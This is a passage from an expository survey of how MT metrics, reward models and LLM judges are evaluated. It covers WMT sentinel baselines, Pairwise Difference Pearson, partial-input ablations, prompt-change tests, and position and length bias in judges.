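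The source-only sentinel gives all translations of the same source equal scores, so its acc_eq is the share of human ties. At WMT23 it scored 0.231, 0.428 and 0.240 on the three language pairs, matching the shares above. No other metric can score lower, because calibration can always treat every pair as a tie.

Calibration also treats metrics unequally. GEMBA-MQM and MaTESe give many translations the same score because they add up penalties for whole errors. Calibration uses a threshold to turn close scores into ties, but it cannot break ties that already exist. To measure this disadvantage, Perrella and colleagues made a sentinel version of each metric by adding random noise to its scores. The noise was too small to reverse the order of scores that already differed, so its only effect was to break ties at random. A fair test should not rank the noisy version above the original.

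They then randomly removed tied or untied pairs from the Chinese-to-English data to create test sets with between 0% and 68% human ties. With few human ties, both noisy versions clearly beat the originals. With none, noisy GEMBA-MQM would have ranked second among the metrics compared, and the original second to last. When people prefer one of two translations, a metric that ties them gets no credit, whereas breaking the tie at random is right half the time. The noisy versions' advantage shrank as human ties became more common.

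Calibrating on separate data does not solve the problem. When Perrella and colleagues set ε on a fifth of the test set and varied the share of ties in that fifth, the rankings changed, and continuous metrics did badly if the share differed much from that in the remaining data. The share is hard to predict, as it ranged from 15% to 53% in the MQM data from 2020 to 2023. They still prefer calibrating on separate data to calibrating on the test set, but they do not claim to have found a fair method.

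### WMT24: a floor that BLEU barely clears

The organisers dropped Pearson correlation the next year. Freitag, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?*, explain that people mostly use metrics to rank systems or translations, and seldom to estimate absolute quality. After the change, the source-only sentinel could no longer gain from predicting how difficult a source text was to translate, and it finished in the bottom cluster.

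The candidate-only sentinel did much better. It scored 0.650 overall, above the 0.640 of CometKiwi, a neural metric that uses both the source and the translation, though the two were in the same significance cluster. In English to German it had a higher acc_eq than COMET-22 (0.517 against 0.482), but at ranking Japanese-to-Chinese systems it scored only 0.610, far below BLEU's 0.740.

The source-only sentinel, which never receives the translation, also served as a baseline for other metrics. In English to German, its acc_eq was 0.429, while BLEU, which compares the translation with a reference, scored only 0.431. In English to Spanish, the sentinel scored 0.680 and the best metric 0.689. The systems there were so good that about 68% of pairs were tied, so acc_eq could barely distinguish between metrics.

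BLEU could still have had some information about translation quality despite its result. Calling a pair tied is right whenever people tied it, so naming a winner helps only if that choice is more likely to be right than a tie. When ties are this common, a weak metric gets its highest acc_eq by calling nearly every pair a tie, so the score doesn't reflect its modest ability to order translations.

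### WMT25: a sentinel ahead of GPT-4.1

The WMT25 organisers included the candidate-only sentinel and a source-only one retrained on data up to 2024. The candidate-only sentinel was in the 17th of 25 clusters in the combined ranking, which fits Lavie and colleagues' report that the sentinels ranked low throughout, as intended. But on the 14 language pairs with references, its average acc_eq was 0.494, higher than that of all twelve LLM judges, the best of which, GPT-4.1, had 0.489.

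The segment-level results as a whole surprised the organisers. Simple metrics such as chrF also did well at that level. The organisers suggested that harder sources, longer segments, fewer segments per language pair and a wider range of languages may have contributed. Changing the system-level statistic made little difference, and they left the segment-level question open.

Ties probably explain much of the gap between the sentinel and the language models. The source-only sentinel scored 0.193, so about 19% of pairs were tied in the human scores. A metric that assigned random decimals without ties would order half of the remaining 81% correctly, scoring about 0.40. Eleven of the twelve language models scored below that. Yet Claude 4 (0.352) and Command A (0.382) were among the best at ranking systems, so their scores clearly contained information. An informative metric can score below random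 decimals if it often gives different translations the same round number. GPT-4.1's low score is less likely to reflect a lack of ability, since GEMBA-v2 scored 0.533 using the smaller GPT-4.1 mini.

Human ties were more common, at 33%, in the two language pairs without references, English to Italian and English to Maasai, so coarse scores should lower a metric's result less there. All twelve language models did score higher on these pairs. Claude 4 rose to 0.419 and Command A to 0.443, while the candidate-only sentinel stayed at 0.492 and fell just behind GPT-4.1 at 0.496. But these are only two pairs, and they differ from the others in more than ties. Ties also cannot explain the weakest result, Llama 4 Maverick's 0.176, which is below the minimum that calibration should guarantee, though missing scores might.

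At system level, the candidate-only sentinel scored 0.572 on the pairs with references. This was not far above the source-only sentinel's 0.509, which is about what a metric would score if it rated all systems equally. When the organisers excluded translation systems that had likely been tuned on metrics, the candidate-only sentinel's score rose to 0.684, the largest gain of any evaluator, while the source-only sentinel's score barely changed.

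Probably nobody tuned a system on a sentinel. But the candidate-only sentinel has the same base model as COMET-22 and similar training data, and Kovacs and colleagues had already found that selecting translations with one neural metric also inflates the scores of others. The jump suggests that tuning gives translations some feature that is visible without the source and that trained metrics overrate. Alternatively, the remaining systems, mostly general-purpose language models and online services, may have happened to be easier to rank from their output alone.

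WMT25 also included a case where a metric without the source or the instructions should fail. Some systems translating into Serbian used the Latin alphabet when the task required Cyrillic, and annotators gave many of these translations less than 10 out of 100. Lavie and colleagues measured how well each evaluator identified such disastrous translations using the F1 score, which combines the share of disastrous translations found with the share of flagged translations that were disastrous. GPT-4.1 scored 74% and the candidate-only sentinel 32%, because good Serbian in the Latin alphabet looks correct to an evaluator that doesn't have the instructions. In Bhojpuri, where the faulty output mixed languages, the sentinel scored 54% and GPT-4.1 39%.

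### Pairwise Difference Pearson

Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP), which WMT26 adopted in a modified form, is an alternative to acc_eq. Dilanni and Deutsch calculate it from the differences in metric scores, Δm, and in human scores, Δh, over all segments together. Each pair of translations counts twice, once in each direction, so the average differences are zero and the formula is

PDP = Σ ΔmΔh / √(ΣΔm² × ΣΔh²)

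If all segments have the same number of translations, PDP equals the ordinary correlation after subtracting each segment's average from both sets of scores, so the source-only and reference-only sentinels get 0. They also get 0 under segment grouping, but because that method calculates a separate correlation for each segment, a trivial error determines a segment's whole correlation when the other translations are perfect. In PDP, the same error has little effect compared with serious errors in other segments.

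Unlike acc_eq, PDP depends on the size of the score differences. Suppose a metric gets the direction right in nine pairs where the human scores differ by 1 point, and wrong in a tenth pair where they differ by 25 points. If the metric's own scores differ by 1 point in every pair, its acc_eq is 0.9 and its PDP is −0.20.

On the WMT24 data for English to German, the candidate-only sentinel ranked 6th of 26 metrics under acc_eq and 16th under PDP, with a score of 0.223. To find out why, Dilanni and Deutsch built an artificial metric for each MQM category that captured all the errors in that category and no others. The acc_eq scores of these metrics correlated more strongly with the number of errors in the category (a rank correlation of 0.66) than with how severely annotators penalized each one (0.30). Under PDP, the correlations were 0.40 for number and 0.74 for severity. They argue that the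 sentinel finds many small fluency errors, which are often enough to change the order of two similar translations but lower the score only slightly.

Dilanni and Deutsch assumed that a good statistic would rank sentinels low, so the sentinel's lower rank cannot by itself prove that PDP is the better statistic. Their comparison with human annotators is more independent of that assumption. On English to German at WMT23, they treated two further rounds of human annotation as metrics. These ranked first and second under PDP, but only fifth and eighth under acc_eq.

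PDP has weaknesses too. One extreme score can distort it, as with any Pearson correlation. It also penalizes a metric less than acc_eq does for overrating every translation by one system. Dilanni and Deutsch consider this a strength, because system-level tests are meant to catch that fault. The sentinel still scored higher under PDP than chrF (0.192) and BLEU (0.151).

At WMT26, the source-only sentinel would therefore have been redundant at segment level, but the candidate-only sentinel would still have shown how much agreement a metric can reach without checking the meaning. WMT's announced baselines included neither sentinel.

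### The fluency objection

A candidate-only metric may deserve a respectable rank, because fluency is part of quality and a reader can judge it without the source. On this view, the sentinel's agreement with human judgments is legitimate when it compares translations of the same segment, and only its reliance on source difficulty is a shortcut.

*Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (Shayegh, Peter and colleagues, 2025) splits the MQM penalties from five WMT datasets into adequacy errors, which concern meaning, and fluency errors. In 67% to 74% of system pairs, depending on the dataset, the system with better adequacy also had better fluency. Ranking systems by fluency penalties alone therefore agrees with the full MQM ranking on 76% of pairs. Ranking by adequacy alone agrees on 96%, mainly because the systems differed more in adequacy.

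Shayegh and colleagues also trained a candidate-only metric, FluencyX, to predict only fluency penalties. It ordered 70% of system pairs the same way as the full MQM score, slightly fewer than BLEU (73%) and well below MetricX-24 (88%), a leading neural metric. Since WMT data favour metrics that focus on adequacy, the choice of systems might have lowered FluencyX's accuracy. They therefore created artificial systems with larger differences in fluency. For each segment, they ranked the real translations by fluency and gave the best to one artificial system, the second best to another, and so on. They did the same for adequacy. On this more balanced set, FluencyX ordered 68% of pairs correctly and still ranked 12th of 13 metrics, which is appropriate because a metric that measures only fluency should not rank high on either set.

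However, when one system was more adequate and the other more fluent, FluencyX scored the more adequate one higher 22% of the time. This could reflect ordinary errors rather than sensitivity to adequacy, since random choices would favor the more adequate system half the time.

Shayegh and colleagues found stronger evidence in a second experiment. They compared translations of the same source with equal fluency penalties but different adequacy penalties, then did the reverse. After adjusting for the spread of each kind of score, they found that FluencyX, which had never received a source text or an adequacy rating, responded more to adequacy (0.202) than to fluency (0.145).

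One possible reason is that mistranslations often read oddly. Shayegh and colleagues scored each translation by the probability assigned to it by Gemma 3, a general language model not trained on translation ratings for this purpose. The scores responded about equally to adequacy (0.212) and fluency (0.231), which supports this explanation. Training may also teach a metric to treat clumsy phrasing as a sign of wrong meaning, if the two occurred together in the rated data. A metric could also learn to recognize the style of weak systems, which make more errors of every kind. The experiment compared translations from different systems, so it cannot separate these explanations.

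How much to reward fluency is partly a choice. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, argue that an imbalance between adequacy and fluency is not necessarily a bias, because nobody knows what a representative set of translation systems would look like. They also criticise the artificial systems of 2025 because sorting translations by quality makes each system unrealistically consistent, which distorts tests that depend on how much scores vary.

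Their alternative keeps the real systems but gives them unequal weights. The balance is

β = σₐ² / (σₐ² + σ_f²)

where σₐ² and σ_f² are the weighted variances of the systems' adequacy and fluency penalties. A user picks a value of β, and an algorithm finds the weights that achieve it while staying as close to equal as possible. On the Chinese-to-English data from 2023, changing β repeatedly changed the order of several versions of MetricX and XCOMET. On English to German from 2024 the order hardly moved. Shayegh and Kazemi recommend that users decide which of two slightly flawed translations they would prefer, one more accurate and the other more natural, and then choose β to match.

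This supports giving the candidate-only sentinel some credit, and more if the user values natural prose, but it does not justify the sentinel's tenth place at WMT23. In Chinese-to-English translation, its scores had a 0.783 correlation with the source-only sentinel's, and about two-thirds of its correlation with human ratings disappeared when comparing only translations of the same source. Its scores reflected how hard the sentence was to translate more than how well it had been translated.

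### Source-only scores as a measure of difficulty

A source-only metric predicts the score a text's translation is likely to receive, so a low prediction marks the text as difficult. Test designers need difficult texts because modern systems translate ordinary ones so well that many scores are tied. The WMT25 organisers chose their source segments with a source-only difficulty estimator, which Lavie and colleagues credit to the same 2025 work as the retrained source-only sentinel. Annotators then rated only the half of the inputs whose translations differed most.

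Choosing only hard sources may also weaken the shortcut, because difficulty explains less of the variation in human scores when all the segments are similarly difficult. In the earlier invented example, the segment effects had a variance of 4, and an evaluator that used only those effects had an ungrouped correlation of 0.63 with human scores. If selection cut that variance to 1 and left everything else unchanged, the correlation would fall to 0.38.

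However, the estimator's mistakes affect which texts enter the test set. It learned difficulty from past human scores, and MQM adds up penalties over a whole segment, so a long text can score worse than a short one even if its sentences are no harder. An estimator trained on those totals may select some texts mainly because they are long.

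## Reward models and judges that do not see the prompt

Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so an evaluator that received only the prompt would have to guess and would score 50%. The informative baseline for reward models and judges receives only the responses, or a few facts about them such as their lengths. It is the counterpart of the candidate-only sentinel.

Researchers have published few such baselines for text-only reward models. RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, appears to have no published score for an evaluator that reads only the responses or only their lengths. There is more evidence for summaries and dialogue, and for judges of images, video and music, where one input is easy to remove.

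### Simple correlates in dialogue and summaries

Durmus and colleagues compared learned dialogue metrics with the reply's length and its perplexity, both computed without the preceding conversation. Perplexity measures how improbable the wording is under a language model, here GPT-2. On TopicalChat, a set of conversations about eight broad topics, a simple combination of length and perplexity correlated with human ratings significantly better than any learned metric, the best of which, USL-H, reached 0.318. On PersonaChat, the combination came close to USL-H's 0.496. On DailyDialog, perplexity alone matched USL-H, whose correlation there was only 0.094.

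USL-H's scores also correlated slightly more strongly with reply length (0.506 on PersonaChat and 0.359 on TopicalChat) than with human ratings. Length and perplexity are somewhat related to quality, because a longer reply can be more engaging and a less surprising one more fluent. But neither can show whether a reply fits what the other speaker just said.

For summaries, the cue was density, the measure of copying that ranked systems as well as trained metrics did. To remove it, Durmus and colleagues trained a network to predict both faithfulness and density, but reversed the training signal from the density prediction so that the network learned to discard information about copying. The resulting metric ordered 85% of all system pairs correctly, against 78% for FactCC-Electra, which has the same base model. Among faithful systems that copied little, accuracy rose from 28% to 59%. Since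 accuracy on the full set of systems rose even without a useful cue, the network must have learned to use better evidence of faithfulness.

### Judges without the picture

A judge of image questions receives a picture, a question about it and two answers. The benchmark study *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) included runs without the picture. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), Zou, Sridhar and colleagues tested six models with and without the picture on that benchmark and on VL-RewardBench, which concentrates on cases that strong models find difficult. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, no model lost more than 2.9 points without the picture, and two scored slightly higher. On VL-RewardBench, the losses ranged from 1.9 to 4.0 points.

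Trained reward models gave similar results. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, trained models on three datasets of answers about images and tested each on held-out pairs from the same dataset. Models trained and tested without the images were on average only 1.2 points less accurate than models that had them.

In *Style over Substance*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied EmoPrefer-V2, in which people watch a video clip and choose the more accurate of two descriptions of the emotions in it. One of their baselines was a logistic regression that used only the lengths of the two descriptions and the names of the models that wrote them. It nearly matched a trained judge that had the descriptions, the video and the sound.

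Music was an exception. In *What Do Audio-Language Judges of Generated Music Listen For?*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) had five models rate generated clips. The models' ratings of musical quality correlated with experts' ratings at 0.11 to 0.31 when the models had the audio, and at 0.01 to 0.05 when they did not.

The table lists some of these results, most of which are percentages of pairs. EmoPrefer uses a weighted F1 score, for which guessing gives about 50, and the music result is a correlation.

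| Test | Evaluator | Input removed | Full-input score | Ablated score | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLLM-as-a-Judge | GPT-4o | Picture | 66.5 | 65.5 | 50 |
| VL-RewardBench | GPT-4o | Picture | 61.1 | 57.9 | 50 |
| VLFeedback | Trained reward model | Picture | 87.1 | 85.4 | 50 |
| POVID | Trained reward model | Picture | 100.0 | 99.5 | 50 |
| RLHF-V | Trained reward model | Picture | 87.0 | 85.5 | 50 |
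| EmoPrefer-V2 | Trained judges | Video and sound | 66.8 | 66.5 | About 50 |
| EmoPrefer-V2 | Trained judge; logistic regression | All but length and writer | 66.8 | 65.8 | About 50 |
| MusicEval, quality | Qwen3-Omni | Audio | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0 |

Some of the high ablated scores are explained by how the datasets were built. POVID's worse answers are good answers with false details inserted. Li and colleagues found that models learned to associate descriptive details irrelevant to the question with bad answers, which they can do without seeing the picture. In EmoPrefer-V2, every pair contrasts two of seven writers, whose win rates range from 32% to 79%. The writer's name alone gives a score of 65.5, and length alone gives 56.1. The judges did not receive the names, but a simple word-based classifier could identify the writer from the text 99.5% of the time.

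Length also helps predict the better response in the image datasets. Always choosing the longer response would be right for 67.8% of RLHF-V's training pairs and 59.8% of VLFeedback's. In POVID the better response is longer only 31.5% of the time, so choosing the shorter one would be right for about 68% of pairs. When Li and colleagues balanced the lengths in the test sets, the accuracy of the text-only models fell only slightly, so these models must have used other cues as well.

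On MLLM-as-a-Judge, the main cue was informativeness, or how far an answer goes beyond a minimal reply. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o choose the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the picture or considering correctness. People had preferred that answer in 68% of pairs, so always choosing it would have beaten all six judges, the best of which scored 66.9% with the picture.

Informativeness is partly a legitimate criterion, since judges are instructed to look for depth and detail, but it becomes a shortcut when the additional details are false. GPT-4o's accuracy was 59 points lower on pairs where people preferred the less informative answer, which works out at about 26% on those pairs and 85% on the rest. When the researchers balanced the two kinds of pair, the judges' accuracy fell to around 55%. Length explains only part of GPT-4o's 59-point gap, which shrank to 45 points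 when the answers were made equally long.

### Features of text responses

The evidence is less direct for ordinary text preferences. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) reports that reward scores rose strongly with response length on three datasets, covering long-form questions, technical questions and conversation. However, this correlation describes the reward model, and measuring how well length alone predicts preferences would also require knowing how often the longer response was preferred.

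On HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset of conversations from Anthropic, length alone is probably a weak guide. The preferred responses average 956 characters and the rejected ones 940, according to Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*. They tested whether four explicit features would help reward models that already had the full text. The features were length, toxicity, whether the response is a refusal, and its similarity in meaning to the prompt. Adding all four raised the pairwise accuracy of ten models by 7 to 11 percentage points. The results for the best model, based on DeBERTa, also show each feature's separate effect:

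| Added to the text | Pairwise accuracy | Shortcut or quality? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72% | |
| Refusal | 74% | Depends on whether the request is harmful |
| Length | 75% | A shortcut unless the prompt calls for more or less detail |
| Similarity to the prompt | 77% | Evidence of relevance, but repeating the question also raises it |
| Toxicity | 78% | Mostly quality, since the labels partly concern harmlessness |
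| All four | 83% | Mixed |

The separate gains add up to 16 points but the joint gain is only 11, so the features' contributions overlap. All four features come from text the model already had, so the improvement shows that the original model did not use some of the information in that text. Unlike an ablation, the experiment does not test how well the features would do alone, which would require an evaluator without the text.

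### The first half of a response

Another kind of ablation removes part of the response. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cut the responses in preference datasets to a fraction of their length, trained reward models on what was left, and tested the models on RewardBench, where guessing scores 50%. The last row of the table uses SHP, a dataset of responses written by people.

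| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 55.6% |
| SHP | 70.1% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 67.1% |

Accuracy changed more within individual categories than in total, and in opposite directions. With 40% of the Skywork responses, accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 80.7% to 70.4%, while accuracy on reasoning rose from 70.4% to 81.0%. RLHFlow's improvement at 50% came almost entirely from reasoning, which rose from 59.8% to 83.7%, while the other three categories each changed by less than 3 points. The missing parts evidently mattered, but their effects roughly cancelled out across categories or, for RLHFlow, raised overall accuracy.

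Qi and colleagues conclude that the signal separating good responses from bad ones is concentrated near the beginning. That signal could be evidence of quality, since a response that misreads the question or refuses a harmless request often does so in its first sentence. But the opening also shows tone, formatting and perhaps who wrote the response. Truncated responses can also still differ in length, because removing the same proportion of text from each leaves the longer one longer.

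The experiment can't separate these possibilities. It also mainly shows what a model can learn from half a response, since the reward models were apparently given the full responses during testing. In another experiment, Qi and colleagues shortened the responses at the time of scoring. They based the score on how much more likely a preference-trained language model is to write a response than the model it started from. Agreement with the labels was already high for the opening and rose as more text was included, so the later text contributed. A more decisive test would insert a serious error into the second half of the better response and check whether the preference reverses.

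### What an ablated score can prove

A high ablated score shows that an evaluator can pass the test without the missing input, but not that an evaluator with the full input ignores that input. If the longer response happened to be better 70% of the time, a program that only measured length would do well on the test, but so would a perfect judge.

Natural language inference provides a precedent here too. In *Partial-input Baselines Show That NLI Models Can Ignore Context, but They Don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) asked whether models still used the premise after training on data full of clues to the answer in the hypothesis alone. They wrote 600 test examples with edited premises and found that a RoBERTa model could change its answer in response to the edits. It had learned to use the premise even though its training data often made the premise unnecessary.

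A small change in a judge's accuracy when an input is removed is also weak evidence that the judge ignores that input. If removing the picture turned 10% of verdicts from right to wrong and 9% from wrong to right, accuracy would fall by only one point even though 19% of the verdicts had changed. Zou and colleagues found that pictures helped more on pairs where the less informative answer was better, a difference that an average over all pairs partly hides.

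It is more useful to examine the pairs where a cue favours the response that annotators rejected, but mislabelled pairs can make a good judge look biased. Suppose the better response is also the more informative one in 80% of pairs, and annotators mislabel 20% of pairs at random. The labels will then favour the more informative response in 68% of pairs, the same share as on MLLM-as-a-Judge. A judge that always identified the better response would agree with 94% of the labels on those pairs. On the other 32%, half of the labels would be wrong, so the judge's measured accuracy would be only 50%, and the 44-point gap would come entirely from annotation errors.

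GPT-4o's 26% is well below that 50%, and Zou and colleagues have other evidence of a real bias. When they asked a judge the original question directly, it often answered correctly, but when judging it chose a response that contradicted its own answer. The explanation is harder to rule out for EmoPrefer-V2, where each label comes from one annotator. On pairs where the label went against the writers' usual win rates, trained judges sided with the win rates 63% to 80% of the time, but some of those labels may have been wrong.

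Li and colleagues provide better evidence by testing reward models on datasets they were not trained on. Their models, trained and tested with pictures, averaged 91.4% accuracy on held-out pairs from the training dataset but 68.1% on pairs from the other two datasets. Text-only models also did well on the training dataset's held-out pairs and poorly on the other datasets. On those other datasets, the models with pictures were on average 39.5 points less accurate on pairs the text-only model got wrong than on pairs it got right. Harder or mislabelled pairs could explain some of that gap, but the pattern would be expected if the models with pictures had learned many of the same text cues.

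A low ablated score may mean only that a particular baseline failed to find a cue. A general-purpose judge tested without the picture may not have learned which kinds of answer tend to win in that dataset, whereas a model trained on the dataset without pictures has had the chance to. Training without pictures also gets a model used to their absence. Li and colleagues' models lost 2.8 points when the pictures were removed only at test time, more than twice the loss of models trained and tested without them.

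A partial-input baseline, even a well-trained one, cannot find a shortcut that needs both parts of the input. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built artificial datasets with trivial patterns that no hypothesis-only model could detect, because they appeared only when the premise and hypothesis were combined. They also found such patterns in SNLI, where adding simple clues from the premise let a hypothesis-only model solve 15% of the examples that had counted as hard.

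The similarity feature used by Oprea and Bâra could also be a shortcut for reward models that see the prompt. Such a model might reward a response for repeating the question, regardless of whether the response answers it. An evaluator that never sees the prompt cannot use this shortcut because it cannot calculate how similar the response is to the prompt.

An evaluator can use an input for the wrong purpose, as one of the music judges did. Without audio, the judges scored close to zero, no better than the 0.08 that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated the text prompt alone could achieve, so they were using the audio. But when Qwen3-Omni, the strongest judge, rated musical quality, its ratings followed the experts' ratings of how well the clip matched the prompt (with a weight of 0.37) much more than their ratings of quality (0.07).

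### Changing the prompt

The follow-up test keeps the same responses but changes the prompt so that the preference should reverse. In the earlier example about the president of South Africa, the user preferred GPT-4's long, careful answer to the two-word answer "Jacob Zuma". If the question is changed to who was president in 2015, the short answer is correct. An evaluator that relies on length, caution or the writer's style will still choose the long one.

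Suppose a test presents the same two responses under two versions of each prompt, and the better response under one version is the worse one under the other. An evaluator that sees only the responses makes the same choice both times, so it is right exactly once per pair and scores 50%. This holds for any cue in the responses, including cues the test's designers didn't anticipate. The test does not rule out cues that combine prompt and response, such as shared words.

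Replacing prompts at random is an easier but weaker test. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) scored each response from the HelpSteer2 dataset with its own prompt and with four unrelated ones. For six text reward models, the response's own prompt gave the highest score 88% to 99% of the time, against 20% by chance. When a stock reply replaced the real response, the rate was only 19% to 21%, so the models were responding to the match between prompt and response and not just to prompts that raise every score.

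These reward models' scores depend on the prompt, but their preference between two relevant responses might not. Suppose two responses get rewards of 5 and 4 under their own prompt and 2 and 1 under an unrelated one. Both scores fall by 3, so the preference stays the same. A reward model that only checked whether responses were on topic and then favoured the longer one would easily pass the random-prompt test.

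Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) found in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* that removing the problem statement had little effect on reward scores, whereas changing numbers or disrupting the reasoning in a solution affected them significantly. This need not conflict with the results for mismatched prompts. A worked solution often restates the problem, so a reward model may be able to infer much of a missing prompt, while an unrelated prompt contradicts the solution.

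*Omni-Reward* (2025) comes closer to the full test by changing the criteria for a good response. It first recorded which response each judge preferred without stated criteria. It then supplied criteria and compared the judge's accuracy on pairs where they supported its original preference with its accuracy on pairs where they reversed it. Accuracy was 26.3% lower on the reversed pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 18.5% lower for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge that ignored the criteria and repeated its original choices would get every supported pair right and every reversed pair wrong, a drop of 100%. Both judges therefore used the criteria, though their original preferences may still have influenced them.

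The music study made a similar change to the audio, replacing each clip with another system's clip for the same prompt. It then checked whether each judge's scores followed the experts' ratings of the new clips or the old ones. All five judges' scores followed the ratings of the new clips for how well the music matched the prompt, but only those of Qwen3-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3 clearly did so for musical quality.

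## Experiments that change a cue and leave the content alone

Changing the question tests whether an evaluator checks a response against it. Other experiments keep the question fixed and change one feature of a response that should not affect its quality, such as its position in the judge's prompt, its length or its formatting. If verdicts change by more than chance, the edit caused the difference. Ordinary test data cannot isolate the effect of such a feature, because a longer answer, for example, may also be a better one.

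*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, by Lianmin Zheng and colleagues (2023), is an important early paper. According to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, by Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), it described how LLM judges can favour responses in a particular position, longer responses and their own answers. Others have since added many more cues, and the CALM benchmark collects tests for twelve biases.

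### Counting changed verdicts

The simplest edit swaps the order of the two responses. In a hypothetical test, a judge sees each of 100 pairs in both orders and has to name a winner each time, which makes 200 verdicts.

| What the judge picks | Pairs | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| The better response both times | 54 | 108 |
| The worse response both times | 8 | 0 |
| Whichever response comes first | 30 | 30 |
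| Whichever response comes second | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 146 |

The winner changes with the order in 38% of these pairs (the flip rate) and stays the same in the other 62% (the consistency). Exactly one of the two verdicts on each flipped pair is wrong, so researchers can count these errors without knowing which response is better.

The judge's accuracy over both orders is 146 out of 200, or 73%. It would score 84% on a test that always put the better response first and 62% on one that always put it second. This problem occurs in practice. Lukassen and colleagues found that CALM's data always showed the better response first, and they shuffled the order before using it.

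Some researchers instead report position bias, which is the difference between 50% and the share of verdicts that favor the first response. In the example, 122 of 200 verdicts (61%) favor the first response, so the bias is 11 points. Without ties, the bias always equals half the difference between the two kinds of flip, here (30 − 8)/2. A judge that flipped 20 pairs towards each position would have a flip rate of 40% but no position bias by this measure.

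For other cues, researchers compare the verdict on the edited text with the verdict on the original. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) uses each judge's own verdict on the clean text as the baseline, and points out that this measures stability and not correctness. Some verdicts also change by chance, since a language model may answer the same prompt differently the second time. Lukassen and colleagues therefore send every original prompt twice and calculate

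excess = share of verdicts changed by the edit − share changed by repetition

If 12% of verdicts change after the edit and 5% change after a repeat without the edit, the excess is 7 percentage points. They call the excess a bias only if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval is above 5 points.

The result can also depend on which response has the cue. Adding a fake citation to the worse response will reveal a judge's bias toward citations but not a bias against them, because a bias against them leads the judge to the right answer. Lukassen and colleagues add citations and padding to each response in turn. A single flip rate can also combine good and bad changes. Huang and Zhang (2026) make this point about chatbots in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*. When users challenge an answer, the rate counts corrected mistakes and abandoned correct answers alike.

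### Position

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models summarise 200 science articles from the Guardian. Four judges then compared the summaries in pairs. They saw each pair in both orders and could not declare a tie. The prompt gave the article either before or after the two summaries. The table gives percentages of the 1,200 pairs that each judge compared in each layout.

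| Judge | Place of the article | First summary both times | Second summary both times | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Before | 52.3 | 1.0 | 53.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | After | 7.2 | 25.5 | 32.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Before | 10.7 | 17.3 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | After | 10.2 | 35.8 | 45.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | Before | 15.4 | 11.7 | 27.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | After | 8.4 | 40.2 | 48.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Before | 19.3 | 5.9 | 25.2 |
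| GPT-OSS-120b | After | 11.3 | 12.3 | 23.7 |

In seven of the eight rows, the judge tended to favour the summary next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 strongly favoured the first summary in one layout and the second in the other, so a model's preference for the first or last response can change with the layout. A low position-bias figure can be misleading because flips in opposite directions offset each other. With the article first, GPT-4o-mini had a position bias of only 3.3 points but a flip rate of 28%.

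Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges rely on position when they can't find a difference in quality. The summaries were all about the same length and very similar in content, which is consistent with that explanation. But the pairs whose verdicts flipped were hardly more alike than the others, with an average similarity of 0.876 against 0.868, and similar wording is only a rough guide to similar quality.

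For GPT-5-mini with the article first, allowing ties reduced complete reversals from 27.1% to 12.8% of pairs. In another 26.4%, however, the judge declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other, so total disagreement rose to 39.2%. A flip rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers treated ties.

Other recent measurements vary widely:

- *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B.
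- In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 pairs of summaries. It picked the second summary both times in 794 of them, and the first both times in just one.
- Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured position bias for 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human verdicts. It was 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen3 8B.

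If there were no ties, Qwen3 8B's figure would imply a flip rate of at least 38%. The low figures are less informative, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. Qwen3 8B also gave nearly the same verdicts every time Norman and colleagues repeated a prompt, so rerunning the same prompts would not have exposed the bias.

The newest general-purpose models seem to do much better. In October 2026 Lukassen and colleagues tested five of them, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that swapping the answers hardly changed their verdicts. Swapping did change the verdicts of all eight typed decision models, most of which are language models adapted to return a probability for each option instead of text. But the test pairs came from sets of preferred and rejected answers, and many may have been easier to tell apart than two summaries of the same length.

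### Length

Tests for length bias usually pad a response, and the padding must not add value. *BabelJudge* (2026) pads by repeating sentences from the response. The padded version is clearly worse, so a judge that prefers it has made a mistake.

Subtler padding had a small effect in *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026). When a language model added a few explanatory or transitional phrases to answers from nine benchmarks, the average score Llama 3.1 8B gave rose by about 0.16 points on a scale from 1 to 10.

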